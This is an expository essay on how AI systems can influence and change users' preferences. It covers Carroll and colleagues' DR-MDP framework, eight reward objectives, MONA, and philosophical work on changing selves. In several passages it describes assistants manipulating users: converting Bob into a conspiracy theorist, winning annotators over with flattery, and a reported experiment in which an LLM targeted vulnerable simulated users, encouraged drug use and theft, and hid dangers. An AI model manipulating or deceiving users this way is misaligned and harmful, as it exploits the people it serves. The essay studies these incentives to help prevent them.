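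A DR-MDP gives each step a separate reward for every θ in Θ, instead of the one reward that an ordinary Markov decision process gives. It does this because people have opinions about what should happen to them at times when their preferences would be different. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ the person could come to have.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

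In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the assistant's actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the assistant always to show it to him. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

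Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the assistant scores each step by his preferences at that step. Over H steps, always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), and never showing them earns 10H:

| Steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence pays from a horizon of three steps. The first step costs 110 compared with doing nothing, and each later step gains 90.

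Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the reward if the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … has a different distribution under that policy than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the reward. This definition includes side effects, so the system doesn't have to aim at the change. But it requires defining "doing nothing", which is hard for a recommender system that has to recommend something. In another of their examples, they treat recommending ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

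### Which Bob existing methods serve

A standard method maximizes the sum of R(s, a, s′) without specifying whose θ determines R. In practice, whose θ it uses depends on when people give their feedback.

A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks is rewarded according to the user's preferences at the time of each click, so the calculation in the table above applies to it.

If a developer learns a reward model once and then optimizes it over long interactions, the assistant keeps optimizing for the person's initial preferences. If Bob was in his natural state when he gave the labels, the assistant leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy content, and if he returns to his natural state, it influences him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would ask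 for more of the same content once he had been influenced.

An assistant that pursues a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that acts on this preference encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he dislikes the life once he has it and scores it at −10 per step.

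In RLHF, people compare responses after reading them, which resembles scoring everything by the person's final preferences. Under this scoring, influencing Bob is optimal even over a single step. After seeing a conspiracy theory, he scores being shown it at 100, but if the system does nothing, he scores inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and hiding information can likewise be understood as ways to win an annotator's approval by the end of the response.

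They present these correspondences as informal. The argument for them works only if the state reveals the θ of whoever gives feedback, everyone's θ changes by the same rules, and training covers the users the system will meet. Otherwise the learned reward mixes the preferences of different people at different times, like the equal scores fitted to Alice's January and June labels.

The comparison with RLHF is the loosest. It requires treating every token as a step that might sway the annotator, and assuming that annotators return to the same frame of mind before reading each response. If the whole response counts as one step, RLHF looks like an objective with a horizon of one. The annotator is also usually not the user, so the direct incentive is to win over the annotator.

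### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, of which constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are their own proposals:

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
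| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks preferences in, and may still change the person and leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and may still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but only for policies that leave the course of θ unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
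| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with a horizon of one | Allows influence that pays immediately, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One θ* that the designer chooses | Someone has to choose it, and it may still lead the person away from θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every θ rates it at least as highly as inaction:

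EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for all θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ. Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that no other improves on for some θ without making it worse for another.

This test can permit influence. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can encourage either choice, because the undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. For Bob, however, only inaction passes the test.

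### Longer and shorter horizons

The calculation for Bob has a more general version in Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1, which came up in the discussion of assistance games. Let r̄ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step. The theorem states that if, for some ε > 0,

r̄(best policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes it) > ε,

then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough.

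The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps to bring about. The reward lost in those steps, divided by the horizon h, shrinks to zero as h grows, so the total advantage of influence eventually exceeds εh. The theorem covers only changes that cannot be undone, so it doesn't quite apply to Bob's case, but the arithmetic is the same.

The theorem gives developers a reason to keep horizons short. The best recent case for doing so is *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. A MONA agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of its current action, and the overseer can consider long-term effects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can affect its objective through that quantity. *MONA* proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, whereas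 a MONA agent has them only over the current ones and so would gain nothing from Bob's future approval of conspiracy theories.

A MONA agent still has a control incentive over the current approval, so it could benefit from flattering the overseer now. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a short horizon can hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

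Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, changing a person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 per step. Influence is therefore optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

How far ahead a system optimizes isn't always obvious. Suppose a recommender chooses each video to maximize predicted total watch time for the session, and is repeatedly retrained on data from its latest version. The recommender optimizes one choice at a time, but retraining alternates between evaluating the policy and improving it, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the best long-horizon policy, including any influence that policy has on users.

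In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users in short conversations. In single-turn therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. When only 2 percent of users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave the others appropriate advice. Adding safety data to training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

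A horizon of one therefore did not prevent serious harm. But these simulated users already wanted encouragement, so the model exploited their preferences rather than changing them. In another test, closer to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it. Over two turns, the model learned to omit the dangers and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because the simulation made the harmful choice pleasant.

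### Writing the change into the state

The strongest defence of a fixed reward is that a model never needs to include changes in preferences. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued similarly in 1977, urging their colleagues to explain behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. In reward learning, the argument is that anything that affects a person's evaluations can be part of the state, and that some fixed reward over this larger state always gives the right behaviour. On this view, methods that assume a fixed reward need only a richer state.

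The premise about the state is sound, as the earlier example of Alice's hunger and her breakfast showed.

Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective U that scores whole histories, a fixed reward function can represent it. Their Theorem 2 builds an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state contains everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U. This works for any such objective, including all eight in the table, because different histories lead to different final states. A designer who knows what U should be can then use standard algorithms, although the number of states may be enormous.

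The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem takes U as given. If the state includes whether Bob is natural or influenced, each of these is a fixed reward over the larger state:

- a reward of −100 for showing conspiracy theories to natural Bob and 100 for showing them to influenced Bob
- a reward of −100 for showing them to either.

Over three or more steps, they recommend opposite policies. The theorem applies equally to both, so it cannot help the designer choose.

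The obvious choice, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's current condition, which rewards influencing them. One could defend this incentive by claiming that Bob really is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist, but that claim requires a common scale for his scores before and after influence. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of either set of scores, and the incentive depends on those zero points. For example, subtracting 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores leaves his choices unchanged, but always showing him conspiracy theories then gives a total reward of −100, however long the task lasts, so influencing him is never the better policy.

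In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction at every step, both before and after being influenced. But over ten steps, constant inaction yields 50 in real-time reward, while influencing the person at every step but the last yields 185.

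A reward that depends on the person's condition is useful only if the system can identify that condition, and preference datasets usually don't record whether the annotator was tired or had recently changed their mind.

The defender can ask for still more detail in the state. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with the example of Diana, who doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired, but wants the nudges once she is energized. Her scores and transitions are identical to Bob's, so no rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

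Carroll and colleagues concede that this argument relies partly on an incomplete description of the state, since a fuller one would distinguish exercise from conspiracy theories. Someone would still have to decide how much that distinction matters. Bob and Diana cannot settle this, because each gives one answer before their preferences change and another afterward.

### Past and future selves

Philosophers have long debated the same problem for people choosing for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a "present aim theory", in which people act on their present aims and give no special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues relate this theory to the initial-reward objective, perhaps with replanning at every step. In earlier work, Parfit doubted that anyone could evaluate a whole life from no particular time, because people always evaluate it from some moment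 within it.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Alice's January request resembles this agreement. Another character, Aneri, is choosing between police work and conservation. Conservation suits her current values. Police work would change her values, and it would suit the new ones slightly better than conservation suits her current ones.

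Pettigrew's answer is to use a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If influenced Bob has weight w and natural Bob has weight 1 − w, the average scores are:

- 200w − 100 for showing conspiracy theories
- 10 − 110w for doing nothing.

Showing them is better if w is above about 0.35. The answer depends on the weights, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set them. He also has a chapter on whether different selves' utilities can be compared at all, which is the problem with Bob's zero point.

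If the weights match the share of time Bob spends in each condition, an assistant that can influence him can also change the weights. If it influences him throughout ten steps, influenced Bob has a weight of 0.9, and influence scores higher on the weighted average. If it never influences him, that weight is 0, and inaction scores higher. Each policy scores best under the weights it produces, so the weights must be set independently of the policy's results.

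L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed testing a nudge by whether people judge afterwards that it was beneficial. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew proposed that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. Converting Bob passes the earlier test but fails Pettigrew's. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's condition to multi-step policies.

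*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects a premise that all these proposals share, that preferences are the basic source of what people value and of what a system ought to do. Norms are one alternative. A norm might require an assistant to enforce a user's earlier request for a day and then drop it if the user still objects. This would settle Alice's case without weighing her January preferences against her June ones, though people would still have to agree on the norm. Carroll and colleagues accept that rewards may be a poor way to express norms, but reply that a reward over whole histories can represent any behaviour a norm requires.

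Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to specify which preference changes are acceptable. They treat alignment as the control of how preferences develop, and argue that an assistant's influence should keep a person's values coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that the person should endorse the changes on reflection. They divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants to lasting values. Alice could then have held both a commitment to her health and a desire for fast food in both months, with a different layer prevailing each time. But a designer would still have to decide which layer the assistant should serve when they conflict.

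*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) proposes updating the assistant's model of the user quickly, to reduce the risk of locking in old values. This would help someone whose preferences had changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant would switch to conspiracy theories soon after he came to like them, whatever had caused the change.

Researchers who study real conversations also have to judge which influences on users' values are legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for chatbot conversations that distort users' value judgements. It excludes cases where the chatbot helps users articulate values they already held, or corrects a factual mistake and their values adjust naturally. These exclusions seem reasonable, but they are ethical judgements that the researchers made before counting any cases.

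Users' ratings of a conversation don't reliably show whether it changed their values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models. Although the models gave no recommendations and left the decisions to the participants, participants' value priorities shifted on average towards personal concerns with all three models. The shift was temporary, but the participants' favourable ratings did not reflect it, so a reward model trained on those ratings would have had no information about it.
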